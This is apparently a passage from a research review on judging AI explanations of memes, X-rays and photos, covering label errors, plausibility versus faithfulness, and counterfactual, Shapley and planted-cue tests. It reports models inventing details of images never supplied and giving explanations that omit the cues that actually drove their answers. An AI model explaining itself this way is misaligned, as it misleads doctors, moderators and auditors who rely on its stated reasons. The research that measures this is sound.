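Zhou and colleagues show two memes with the gold label "not sarcastic" that models called sarcastic. Gemma 3 27B explained that the first was "subtly mocking the continued enthusiasm" for a behaviour that never changes. Qwen2.5-VL-72B explained that the second made fun of age limits on simple pleasures. Both raters agreed that these explanations met all seven of the study's criteria, including conveying what the person posting the meme meant. Both explanations would score 0 under S_O.

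The gold labels came from a majority vote of three crowd workers, so one worker may have agreed with the model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a minority label is not necessarily an error. But two examples can't show how common such cases are, and these models called nearly every meme sarcastic, so some of their answers would be defensible even if the models understood nothing. The raters may also have noticed the sarcasm only because the explanation pointed it out.

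*Believing without Seeing* gives a rough idea of how often valid answers are marked wrong in a different task, in which blind and low-vision people ask questions about their own photos. For each of three models, an expert reviewed 20 answers that the dataset counted as wrong even though the image supported nearly everything in the explanation. The expert judged 12 of GPT-4o's answers valid, 5 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 3 of LLaVA's. In one case GPT-4o answered "downtown Toronto", but the dataset expected "tall buildings". The problem is probably smaller for memes, because an open question can have more right answers than a choice between two labels. But GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models, had the highest number of valid answers marked wrong, which suggests that the premise becomes less safe as models improve.

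An apparently good explanation of a "wrong" label can mean one of three things:

- **The gold label is wrong.** A crowd worker may have missed the water in the flooded street and labelled the post sincere. Researchers should correct the label and give the explanation full credit.
- **The item is open to interpretation.** One photo in SNLI-VE, the dataset that *e-ViL* corrected to build e-SNLI-VE, shows children asleep in a room, and the sentence is "Kindergarten students napping". Some people consider the furniture enough evidence that it is a kindergarten, while others don't. Researchers could accept either label or record how many annotators chose each.
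- **The statements are true but don't support the label.** Suppose a model calls the flooded-street post sincere because "the photo shows a street and the caption praises the weather". Both statements are true, but they leave out the water. The label is still wrong, so a joint score of 0 is fair.

The first two can be hard to tell apart. *e-ViL* examined 18 items where its authors disagreed with the crowd's label, and attributed 12 disagreements to ambiguity and 6 to workers' errors. Typical ambiguous items depended on reading an emotion from a face or on vague words such as "crowded".

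*VariErr NLI* (2024) separates errors from ambiguity in labels for pairs of sentences, without images. Annotators choose a label and explain it, then judge in a later round whether their own and other people's explanations make sense. For one item, two annotators chose "neutral", one "entailment" and one "contradiction". Only the two who had chosen "neutral" still accepted their own explanations, so the other two labels counted as errors. Another annotator had accepted the explanation for "contradiction", so the result depended on whose judgment counted. A follow-up, *EVADE* (2025), has language models write and check the explanations instead, which is cheaper but could let a model approve its own mistakes.

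Reviewing disputed items can change a joint score noticeably. In the 200-item example, suppose reviewers find that 10 of the 40 "wrong" labels are defensible and that 8 of those have correct explanations. Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, and the share of items with both a correct label and a correct explanation rises from 56% to 60%.

An explanation can be well reasoned and still support the wrong label, because explanations of memes and scans usually offer evidence, not proof. A doctor can reason well from the visible signs to the most likely disease and still be wrong because the patient has a rare one. If the gold label is the only right one, an argument meant to prove a different label must contain a false statement or a faulty step, but an explanation that only offers evidence need not.

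An explanation may be mostly sound even when the label is wrong. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which compares models' reasoning about images with reference steps, found that sound reasoning with a wrong answer was more common than perfect reasoning. Typically, the model used the right method but misread something in the image. Scoring the whole explanation as 0 hides that the method was right, although the right method doesn't help a user who needs the answer.

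### Why consistency isn't enough

Checking whether an explanation supports its own label takes little work because it needs no gold label or reference explanation. However, it misses most wrong labels because the same misunderstanding usually affects both the label and the explanation, as in output C.

The problem is especially clear in the debate system from Lin and colleagues, which produces an argument for each label. If the models follow their instructions, every argument is consistent with its label, but half of the labels are wrong.

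Mei and colleagues had three crowd workers judge whether each explanation logically supported the model's decision about a meme. The explanation supported the decision in 96% of outputs from the model trained with standard reinforcement learning and 100% of those from ExPO-HM. But the models' F1 scores for detecting hateful memes were 74.5 and 81.1, respectively. Because every rated ExPO-HM explanation supported its decision, a consistency check would have caught none of that model's mistakes in the sample.

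An inconsistent output shows that there is an error in the label or the explanation. But inconsistent outputs are too rare for this check to catch most errors. If 4% of the outputs in the 200-item example were inconsistent, that would be 8 items. Even if all 8 had wrong labels, the check would miss the other 32 wrong labels.

Conditional decision entropy, which is lower when a model is more certain of its label, has a similar weakness. In the same study, the model trained with standard reinforcement learning averaged 0.278 for right labels and 0.226 for wrong ones, so it was slightly more certain when it was wrong. ExPO-HM, whose training penalised confident mistakes, averaged 0.019 for right labels and 0.048 for wrong ones. It was less certain when it was wrong, as it should be, but 0.048 still corresponds to about 99% certainty in a yes-or-no decision.

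### Do explanations of wrong labels look different?

If explanations of wrong labels tended to cite different evidence from explanations of correct ones, researchers could use the explanations to find likely mistakes. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, looked for such a difference in three text datasets: descriptions of things such as albums and companies (WikiOntology), news articles (AG News) and film reviews (IMDB). DeepSeek-R1, a language model, labelled each text and explained its choice.

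To decide what counted as evidence, Patil trained simple classifiers that give each word a weight for each class. A word's contribution to a class is this weight multiplied by a measure of how prominent the word is in the text. A positive contribution supports the class, and a negative one counts against it. Patil took up to five of the strongest words of each kind and calculated what share of them the explanation mentioned. The table shows the averages for one type of classifier, logistic regression.

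| Dataset | Supporting words: right label | Supporting words: wrong label | Contradicting words: right label | Contradicting words: wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| AG News | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| IMDB | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

Explanations of correct labels mentioned more supporting words and fewer contradicting words in all three datasets. Patil calls this pattern "support-contra asymmetry". It also appeared with a second type of classifier and with three or seven words instead of five.

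Patil defined supporting and contradicting words relative to the class that the simple classifier chose, which may differ from DeepSeek-R1's label. Suppose a review praises the cast but calls the plot dull. The classifier correctly chooses "negative", while DeepSeek-R1 chooses "positive" and mentions the "great" cast. "Great" counts as a contradicting word because it is evidence against "negative", even though it supports DeepSeek-R1's label. The study therefore doesn't show that explanations of wrong labels undermine themselves. Their contradicting words may largely be there because the explanations support whatever label the model chose.

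In a further test on AG News, removing contradicting words raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 87.7%, compared with 85.4% after removing random words, which showed that the words do affect the model. But this gain, too, may show only that the model moved towards the answer of a classifier trained on the same kind of data.

Flagging texts where DeepSeek-R1 and the classifier disagree would be simpler and wouldn't require reading the explanations. Patil compares averages and doesn't test how many individual mistakes the explanations could reveal. That would be difficult on IMDB, where only 3.5% of the labels were wrong.

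### Checking explanations against the image

Word weights can't capture evidence in a picture. The closest multimodal equivalent is in *Believing without Seeing*, which scores explanations in two ways:

- Visual fidelity is the share of an explanation's claims about the image that a model confirms. One model turns the claims into yes-or-no questions, and another answers them from the image.
- Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. A program hides the answers in the explanation, estimates how strongly the remaining text implies each option, and divides the chosen option's probability by the sum for all options.

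In one example, a model is asked what time of day a photo shows and wrongly answers "noon". Its explanation mentions a clock but not the time on it, and claims that the shadows show the sun at its peak. The explanation implies "noon" with a probability of 0.98, "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01, so contrastiveness is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01), or 0.57. Visual fidelity is 0.50. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, a clear warning. An automatic measure of how well the explanation fits common sense gives 0.88.

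*Believing without Seeing* tested these scores with three models on 500 questions from each of three datasets. The table shows how much higher each score was, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. All scores range from 0 to 1.

| Score | Difference between right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Adds new information | 0.004 |
| Fits common sense | 0.011 |
| Supports the model's answer | 0.100 |
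| Visual fidelity | 0.106 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.119 |
| Visual fidelity × contrastiveness | 0.161 |

Common-sense scores hardly differed between right and wrong answers. Scores for how well an explanation supported the model's answer, a form of consistency, differed more than the argument above might suggest, with somewhat weaker support for wrong answers on average. Combining visual fidelity and contrastiveness distinguished right answers from wrong ones best. The difference in this combined score was 0.301 on multiple-choice questions about everyday photos, but only 0.126 on harder questions from many academic subjects and 0.056 on the photos from blind and low-vision users. It was negative for GPT-4o's answers about those users' photos, which the researchers attribute mainly to valid answers that the dataset counted as wrong.

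These differences in average score between right and wrong answers don't show how many mistakes a user could catch, because many wrong answers can still score well. The size of the difference also depends on how widely a score varies, so a larger difference doesn't always mean the score is better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Output C would probably pass both checks. The street is wet and has no traffic, so a model would confirm the claims about the image. The explanation also supports "not sarcastic" much more than "sarcastic". But it describes a flood as just a wet street. *ExCritique* (2026), a tool for reviewing explanations, addresses this kind of omission. It uses the same two scores, but also identifies the important concepts in the image and question and checks whether the explanation mentions them. This could flag the missing flood if the tool identifies it as important.

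A language model could also look for the faulty step directly. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,997 image-and-text items whose reasoning contained a single error. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, identified the type of error in 66.65% of cases. That model is about a year old, so current models may do better. But every item contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often a model would find fault with sound reasoning. In the 200-item example, a checker that flagged two thirds of the 40 wrong labels and a fifth of the 160 right ones would catch about 27 mistakes and raise 32 false alarms.

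## Faithfulness and why a match with human reasons does not show it

The checks described so far compare an explanation with a reference, a reader's opinion, the item itself or the gold label. None of them shows how the model arrived at its label, so they do not establish faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrasts it with plausibility.

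An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate component that learns to write explanations by training on human-written ones. This training may make its text convincing, but it doesn't make it faithful. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might mistake the explanation for the model's actual reason.

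Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so the two will always diverge on some inputs. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or type of input. Output A might meet that standard if the flood accounts for most of the model's decision, even if the grey sky also contributed a little.

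### Two meanings of "faithful"

Research on multimodal models often uses "faithful" differently. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) calls a reasoning step about an image faithful if it accurately reflects what the image shows. Zhou and colleagues used the word similarly for memes. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) gives the two meanings separate names. "Behavioral faithfulness" means being true to the decision process, and "perceptual faithfulness" means having a basis in the input, which is a form of correctness.

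*Faithful-First* focuses on perceptual faithfulness because researchers can't directly access the model's internal processes. It assumes that behavioral consistency tends to follow once the reasoning is grounded in the input. Output D shows how this assumption can fail, because its explanation is true of the post even though the model does not use the road.

Some researchers combine the two meanings. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models*, Rahman (2026) defines behavioral faithfulness as a property of the reasoning process, but measures it partly by checking whether each step fits the image. Rahman also tests whether the model's behavior changes when the visual evidence changes, and argues that no single check is enough.

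A rater who sees only the post and the explanation can't tell A from D, because they differ only in the model's output for a sunny road. Recruiting more raters, or experts in sarcasm, wouldn't help. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgments of an explanation's quality should not be used to measure faithfulness. They also exclude gold labels, because an explanation of a wrong label can be as faithful as an explanation of a right one.

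### From the same reason to the actual reason

It is still tempting to infer faithfulness when a model gives the same reason as an expert. The argument goes like this:

1. Radiologists say that an X-ray shows pneumonia because part of the lung is opaque.
2. The model also answers "pneumonia" and gives the opacity as its reason.
3. Therefore, the opacity led the model to answer "pneumonia".

The conclusion also needs the premise that the model would be unlikely to mention the opacity unless it had used it in the classification. We often reason this way about people. Someone who accurately describes the inside of a locked room has probably been in it, because they would have few other ways of knowing what it looks like.

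A model can give the same reason as a human without having used that reason to choose its label. Its training data included many explanations of pneumonia, so once it has chosen that label, it can write the usual reason for it. Some reasons, such as lung opacity on chest X-rays, are also so common that they will often match by chance. Training a model on reference explanations makes a match even more likely, but does not require the model to use those reasons when it chooses a label.

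### Chest X-ray answers without the X-rays

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, built a model that couldn't have used the image. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 items from ReXVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, after removing all the images. The model then outperformed every multimodal model in the comparison on a held-out test set, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Asadi and colleagues report that its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference.

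The questions themselves must have revealed a lot. Asadi and colleagues attribute the result to hidden cues in the wording and to patterns in how the benchmark was built. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives "where is the reticular opacity?" as a typical question for a radiologist. Anyone who reads it learns that there is an opacity, even without the X-ray. The model is unlikely to have memorised the test, because the original Qwen model came out about nine months before ReXVQA.

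*Mirage* calls the reference explanations human-written, but Pal and colleagues had GPT-4o write the questions and explanations from radiologists' reports. The model therefore matched GPT-4o's account of what radiologists had found. Asadi and colleagues also don't describe any test in which readers tried to tell the model's explanations from the references, so "indistinguishable" is their own impression. If the comparison with radiologists uses the human results published with ReXVQA, it covers only three radiology residents, who each answered questions about 200 cases.

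The experiment still refutes the argument above, since one counterexample is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If the model gives the right answer and cites an opacity, as the reference does, the opacity can't have led it to that answer, because the model never received the image. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary multimodal models cite findings that didn't lead to their answers, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly don't claim that models never use images.

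They did find related behavior in models without this special training. They asked 200 questions about images they had not attached, and the leading models of late 2025 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described the structures of a kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. On six standard benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. That figure overstates how much they knew, because one benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, and guessing would get about half of those right.

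*Hearsay* (2026) tested newer models and found that small changes in wording could determine the diagnosis. When a prompt asked about a "skin mole" but included no photo, a Claude model diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time, but when the prompt said "skin lesion" instead, the model refused every time. If the model had explained its melanoma diagnoses by describing an irregular, dark mole, that explanation would have been a poor account of what produced them.

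This behavior is easy to spot when the image is missing, because any visual detail must be invented. It is much harder to spot when the image is present, because the description may be accurate even if the model didn't rely on the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats such cases as impossible to observe from the output alone and instead compares the model's responses with and without the image.

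### Do plausibility and faithfulness rise together?

A match could still be a useful sign of faithfulness if the two usually occurred together. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) provides some evidence on this for text without images. Four open-weight models labelled film reviews, news articles about forced labour, and evidence for or against claims about the climate. The models then selected the words that supported their labels, and the researchers compared these with the words people had selected.

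They measured plausibility as the agreement (kappa) between the two selections. Kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film reviews. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 for news articles, depending on the model and the type of forced labour, and from 0.12 to 0.24 for climate claims. People didn't agree closely with each other on the climate claims either, with an average kappa of 0.36.

To measure faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle hid the selected words in the film reviews and news articles and recorded how much the model's preference for the right answer weakened. Overall, hiding the words the model had selected weakened it at least as much as hiding the words people had selected, especially for the first 10% of the text hidden. The two selections often differed on the news articles, so low agreement with people didn't mean that the model had picked words irrelevant to its decision.

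The result partly depends on the order in which the researchers hid words. They started with the selected words that had the largest effect, and the effect was weaker when they hid the model's words in random order. They also tested only correct answers and didn't calculate whether texts with higher agreement had more faithful explanations. The study gives no reason to use plausibility as a substitute for faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

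Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that they can move together or apart. Ten models labelled film reviews and pairs of sentences, then edited each text as little as possible so that their own label would change. The researchers used two measures:

- Faithfulness was the share of edits that really did change the model's label.
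- Human alignment was the share of changes that fell within words people had marked as evidence.

Both measures rose with model size, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.78. But when the researchers told a model to identify the key evidence before it edited the text, its explanations became more like human ones and less faithful to the model's behavior. Comparing only large and small models would not have shown that human alignment can rise while faithfulness falls.

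### What a match can show

A match is evidence that the model can identify good reasons for a label. A model that can explain why a flood makes "Perfect weather for a drive" sarcastic has learned something relevant, whether or not it used that to choose the label. This ability matters if someone wants the model to draft explanations for items whose labels they already know.

Whether a match is also evidence of faithfulness depends on how often unfaithful explanations match. Suppose 100 models label the post by looking at the road and 100 by reading only the start of the caption. If 90 of the first group and 80 of the second mention the flood, then 170 models give the expected reason, and 90 of them (53%) used it, compared with 50% of all 200 models. A match would be much more informative if the second group rarely mentioned the flood, but models that write well are likely to mention it often.

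Comparing a model's explanations with its behavior gives better evidence of faithfulness. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict what a model would do, with and without its explanation. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This suggests that explanations can contain information about how a model decides, though most of the wrong predictions remained wrong.

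Another reply is that the model may write its reasoning before the label, so the reasoning can influence the label. This is a good objection to the claim that explanations are always justifications after the fact, but it doesn't establish where the reasoning came from. Suppose the text-only X-ray model first wrote "there is an opacity in the left lung" and then chose "pneumonia" because of that sentence, without any influence from the opacity itself. A multimodal model could do the same if it guessed the opacity from the question and ignored the image.

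### When does the model's actual reason matter?

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that the importance of faithfulness depends on how an explanation is used, and they consider it essential in medicine, law and finance. In their hypothetical example, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, but its prediction actually depends on the day of the appointment. A doctor who finds the stated reason medically sensible might accept the prediction without checking further.

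In education, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues put plausibility first. A student who asks for the value of 5! needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model had memorized the answer. They worry that developers favour plausible explanations in every field, because models learn from human writing and from people's ratings of their responses, and both encourage text that sounds right to people.

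Their division by field is too broad, because a doctor can use an explanation in different ways. If the explanation points to a shadow on an X-ray, the doctor can look at the shadow and make a diagnosis from it, whatever the model based its classification on. If the doctor can't judge the shadow and wants to know whether to trust the model, the model's actual reason matters much more.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a related argument about models that explain people's decisions rather than their own. It distinguishes predicting a choice, writing a plausible reason for it, and explaining what produced it. Suppose a model predicts which gambles people will accept and attributes their choices to a fear of losses. Accurate predictions and a convincing account don't show that this fear was the cause, because a system could predict the choices from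 other patterns and then add a familiar psychological explanation. Wang would credit the model with an explanation only if it passed a test that such a system would fail, such as one that changes what counts as a loss.

The same standard applies to a model's own labels. A correct label shows that the model can classify the post, and a good explanation shows that it can write a reason. Replacing the flooded street with a sunny road shows more, because it separates A from D. Wang acknowledges an opposing view that a reason counts as an explanation if it helps someone understand or challenge a decision. Wang accepts this view for communication with users, but does not accept such a reason as evidence of what caused the decision.

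In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) put more weight on what people can do with an explanation. They doubt that existing tests of faithfulness suit language models, partly because small changes in a prompt can alter the answer for unrelated reasons. They propose treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. For example, a model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

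This proposal seems to make faithfulness unnecessary, but Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That claim is too strong when the explanation is an argument the reader can check. It is more convincing for another use they suggest, helping developers and regulators audit automated decisions, because an explanation like D's would mislead them about the model.

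An unfaithful explanation can still help users make better decisions, so better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights never show what the model relied on.

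Content moderation can involve both uses. If a model flags a meme and explains that the meme mocks victims of the Holocaust, a moderator can check this and remove the meme for that reason, even if the model reacted to something else. But if the platform removes the meme automatically and sends the user the same explanation, the explanation may be a sound argument for the removal and still have nothing to do with why it happened. The platform also wouldn't know whether the model will flag harmless memes that share the feature it reacted to.

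## Tests of faithfulness for image-and-text models

Most tests of faithfulness build on comparisons like the one with the sunny road, which separated output A from output D. Researchers edit the evidence that an explanation cites, add a cue that the explanation should mention, or check whether it helps someone predict the model's answers. They can also leave the post unchanged and calculate which parts influenced the label and which influenced the explanation.

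### Editing out the cited evidence

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated the comparison. Their method, EDCT for short, assumes that altering a feature the model claims to rely on should change its output in a predictable way. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about an image, then explains the answer by describing the most important visual features.
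2. A language model picks out the features that the explanation cites and writes an instruction for altering each one.
3. An image editor carries out the instruction and leaves the rest of the picture alone as far as possible.
4. The model answers the same question about the edited image and explains itself again.

An LLM judge then gives two scores of 0 or 1. The prediction change score (PCS) is 1 if the new answer fits the edit, and the concept consistency score (NCC) is 1 if the new explanation reflects it. The overall score for an explanation that cites k features is the average of their products:

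CCS = (1/k) × Σ_i PCS_i × NCC_i

The table shows the averages for 120 items from OK-VQA, a set of questions about photos that require outside knowledge.

| Model | New answer fits (PCS) | New explanation fits (NCC) | Both (CCS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL-7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
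| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |

Even the best model failed about a third of the tests. But the scores depend on which language model writes the edits and judges the results. When Qwen3-235B did this instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score dropped from 0.674 to 0.555, about level with the second and third models in the table. The study has no scores for the other models with Qwen3-235B, so we can't tell whether they would have dropped too.

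EDCT would detect that output D is unfaithful. The explanation cites the water, so the editor removes it from the street, and the model still answers "sarcastic". The new explanation might say that the road is clear and the writer hates driving, which would score 1 for the explanation. The overall score would still be 0, because the answer no longer fits the picture. EDCT edits only the picture, though, so it wouldn't reveal that the model relied on the opening words of the caption.

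The test is less reliable when a picture contains several good reasons for the same label. In an example from the 2025 instructions, a model labels a man a doctor, and its explanation mentions his white coat and stethoscope. The editor replaces the stethoscope with headphones, but the man still has his white coat, so "doctor" remains a sensible answer. A judge who expects a new answer would wrongly count the unchanged label as a failure.

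Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) revised the scoring to allow for this in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*. An unchanged answer now passes if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer cites what the editor removed.

This is fairer, but it lets some unfaithful explanations pass. Suppose the image also shows lightning above the flooded street. Once the water is removed, the lightning is still a good reason to call the caption sarcastic. The model behind D would still classify the caption as sarcastic because of its opening words, but its explanation could now mention the lightning and would get full marks. A tester would have to remove the water and the lightning together to catch this. The revised EDCT can make two edits in a row, but only to features that the original explanation cites, and D's cites only the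 water.

The 2026 study also introduced EDCT-Bench, which has 160 items from OK-VQA, 80 driving scenes from DriveLM and 60 questions about spatial relationships from 3DSRBench. A program compares each edited image with the original to check that more than 10% of the pixels in the target area changed and less than 30% of the pixels elsewhere did. Edits that fail twice don't count. The table shows the share of tests that each model passed on both answer and explanation.

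| Model | OK-VQA | DriveLM | 3DSRBench | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

None of the models tested is a leading model today. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first again with Qwen3-235B as the judge, so its earlier lead wasn't only due to a judge from the same company. Models were generally better at updating their answers than their explanations, and sometimes gave a suitable new answer while still citing evidence that was no longer there. The automatic scores seem about as reliable as a person's. Two people who checked a sample agreed with each other in 88% of cases, while one agreed with the automatic score in 86% of cases and the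 other in 88%.

The main objection to EDCT is that a model can fail it for reasons unrelated to its original explanation. In one example, a model identifies a racket by its strings. The editor replaces the strings with a solid surface, but the model gives the same answer and still mentions strings. Ding and colleagues suggest that it either misread the new image or relied on what rackets usually look like. If it misread the image, the second explanation is incorrect, but the first may have been faithful. The low scores on 3DSRBench could partly reflect this problem, since a model that can't detect which way an object faces also can't detect that the editor has turned it around.

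### Comparing what the answer and the explanation draw on

Editing isn't the only way to find out what a model used. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a reward fairly among players who worked together. Here the players are pieces of the input, and the reward is the probability that the model gives its answer. For a piece j, the Shapley value is a weighted average of how much j raises that probability when researchers add it to every possible selection S of the other pieces:

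φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)]

The input has p pieces, |S| is the number of pieces in the selection S, and val(S) is the probability when the model receives only those pieces.

The calculation is short because there are only two pieces, the caption and the photo. The table gives invented probabilities of the label "sarcastic" for the models behind A and D and for a third model, E.

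| What the model receives | A | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Caption only | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Photo only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Shapley value of the caption** | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **Shapley value of the photo** | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

For A, the caption adds 0.1 on its own and 0.7 when the photo is already there, an average of 0.4. For D, the photo never adds anything, so its value is 0.

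MM-SHAP adds up the magnitudes of these values separately for the pieces of text (Φ_T) and the pieces of the image (Φ_I). The text share is Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I), which is 57% for A and 100% for D. Real inputs have many more pieces, so researchers estimate the values from a random sample of selections.

CC-SHAP makes the same calculation twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation. Its score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions. The score is 1 if the answer and the explanation draw on the input in the same way, 0 if the two lists are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. D should get a low score, because its label comes from the caption but its explanation has to draw on the photo to mention the water.

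Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, applied both measures to four models with 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the results for 100 questions about photos.

| Model | Text share: answer | Text share: explanation | CC-SHAP: answer first | CC-SHAP: explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | −0.07 | −0.09 |
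| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The text shares are for explanations written after the answer. All four models relied mostly on text when answering and used the image more when explaining their answers. mPLUG-Owl3, the newest, had the smallest difference between the two and the highest CC-SHAP scores. On a benchmark where models choose between a right and a wrong caption, its CC-SHAP score averaged 0.12 for explanations written after the answer, while the other three models averaged slightly below 0. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

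A text share of 85% includes the question, which any model needs in order to answer, so it doesn't show that the model hardly used the photo. The shift towards the image is also open to interpretation. Parcalabescu and Frank consider it inconsistent that models can answer without relying much on the image, then use it more for their explanations. But an explanation, unlike a one-word answer, has to put visual details into words. A model might recognise a horse by its outline, then use other parts of the photo to describe its mane. A low CC-SHAP score is therefore a reason to suspect that an explanation is unfaithful, but it doesn't prove it.

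Contribution scores also don't show how the image and text work together. A and E have the same Shapley values, but A's model needs both the caption and the photo, while E's adds them up as separate clues. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, raises a related objection to explaining each type of input separately. In one example, a heatmap highlights part of a chest X-ray and another display highlights "cough" in the patient's notes. Both look sensible, but the model may have predicted pneumonia from the word "cough" alone. MM-SHAP would detect a model that ignored the X-ray completely, since the image share would be close to 0. But it can't distinguish A from E, which is a serious limitation for sarcasm and hateful memes, where the meaning often depends on the image and text together.

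CC-SHAP is slow as well. It took about 7 minutes per example on a data-centre graphics processor, and about 25 minutes for the LLaVA-NeXT models, which process each image at several resolutions.

### Planting a cue

An explanation can also be unfaithful because of what it leaves out. D's explanation never mentions that captions beginning "Perfect weather" are usually jokes. To test for omissions, researchers add a cue unrelated to the right answer, such as a note suggesting option B. If the model switches to B, the cue influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention that influence.

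Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried this with 100 questions about which of two marked objects is closer to the camera. The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around one option and the order of the options. The visual cues were a hint written on the image, a thicker box around one object and the objects' left-right positions. They examined cases where the model was right when the cue favoured the correct answer and wrong when it favoured the other. GPT-4.1 then sorted each explanation by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned but dismissed it, or never mentioned it.

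Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, reported using cues much more often than other models, which almost never did. But even these models reported using visual cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned the thicker box or the objects' positions. The figures for o4-mini may be too low because OpenAI provides only a summary of its reasoning.

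Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable. Results from two classification tasks with no planted cues fit this idea. In Waterbirds, models sort birds into land birds and water birds, and the background usually matches the type of bird. Every model's explanations cited the background in a significant share of cases. In CelebA, models classify celebrities as blond or not, and most of the blond people in the dataset are women. Many explanations mentioned the person's gender, but none cited it as a reason for the predicted hair colour. The explanations of a meme classifier influenced by someone's ethnicity might be just as unlikely to cite it.

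Some explanations showed a cue's influence without stating it. The reasoning was correct and led towards the right answer, then switched abruptly to the one the cue favoured. A reviewer could look for such reversals, but they were less common with visual cues, which were also mentioned least often.

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a judge model to decide whether a model used a hint. The judge distinguishes between using the hint in the reasoning and only checking the answer against it at the end. If a model states the suggested answer without any reasoning, the judge must not assume that it used the hint.

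*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models that mention cues are also better at resisting them. The clearest result comes from testing Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 questions about the colours of shapes, all of which it answered correctly without cues.

| Misleading cues | Wrong answers that followed the cues | Of these, no cue mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 | 40 |
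| Marks on the image and a text hint | 49 of 50 | 6 |

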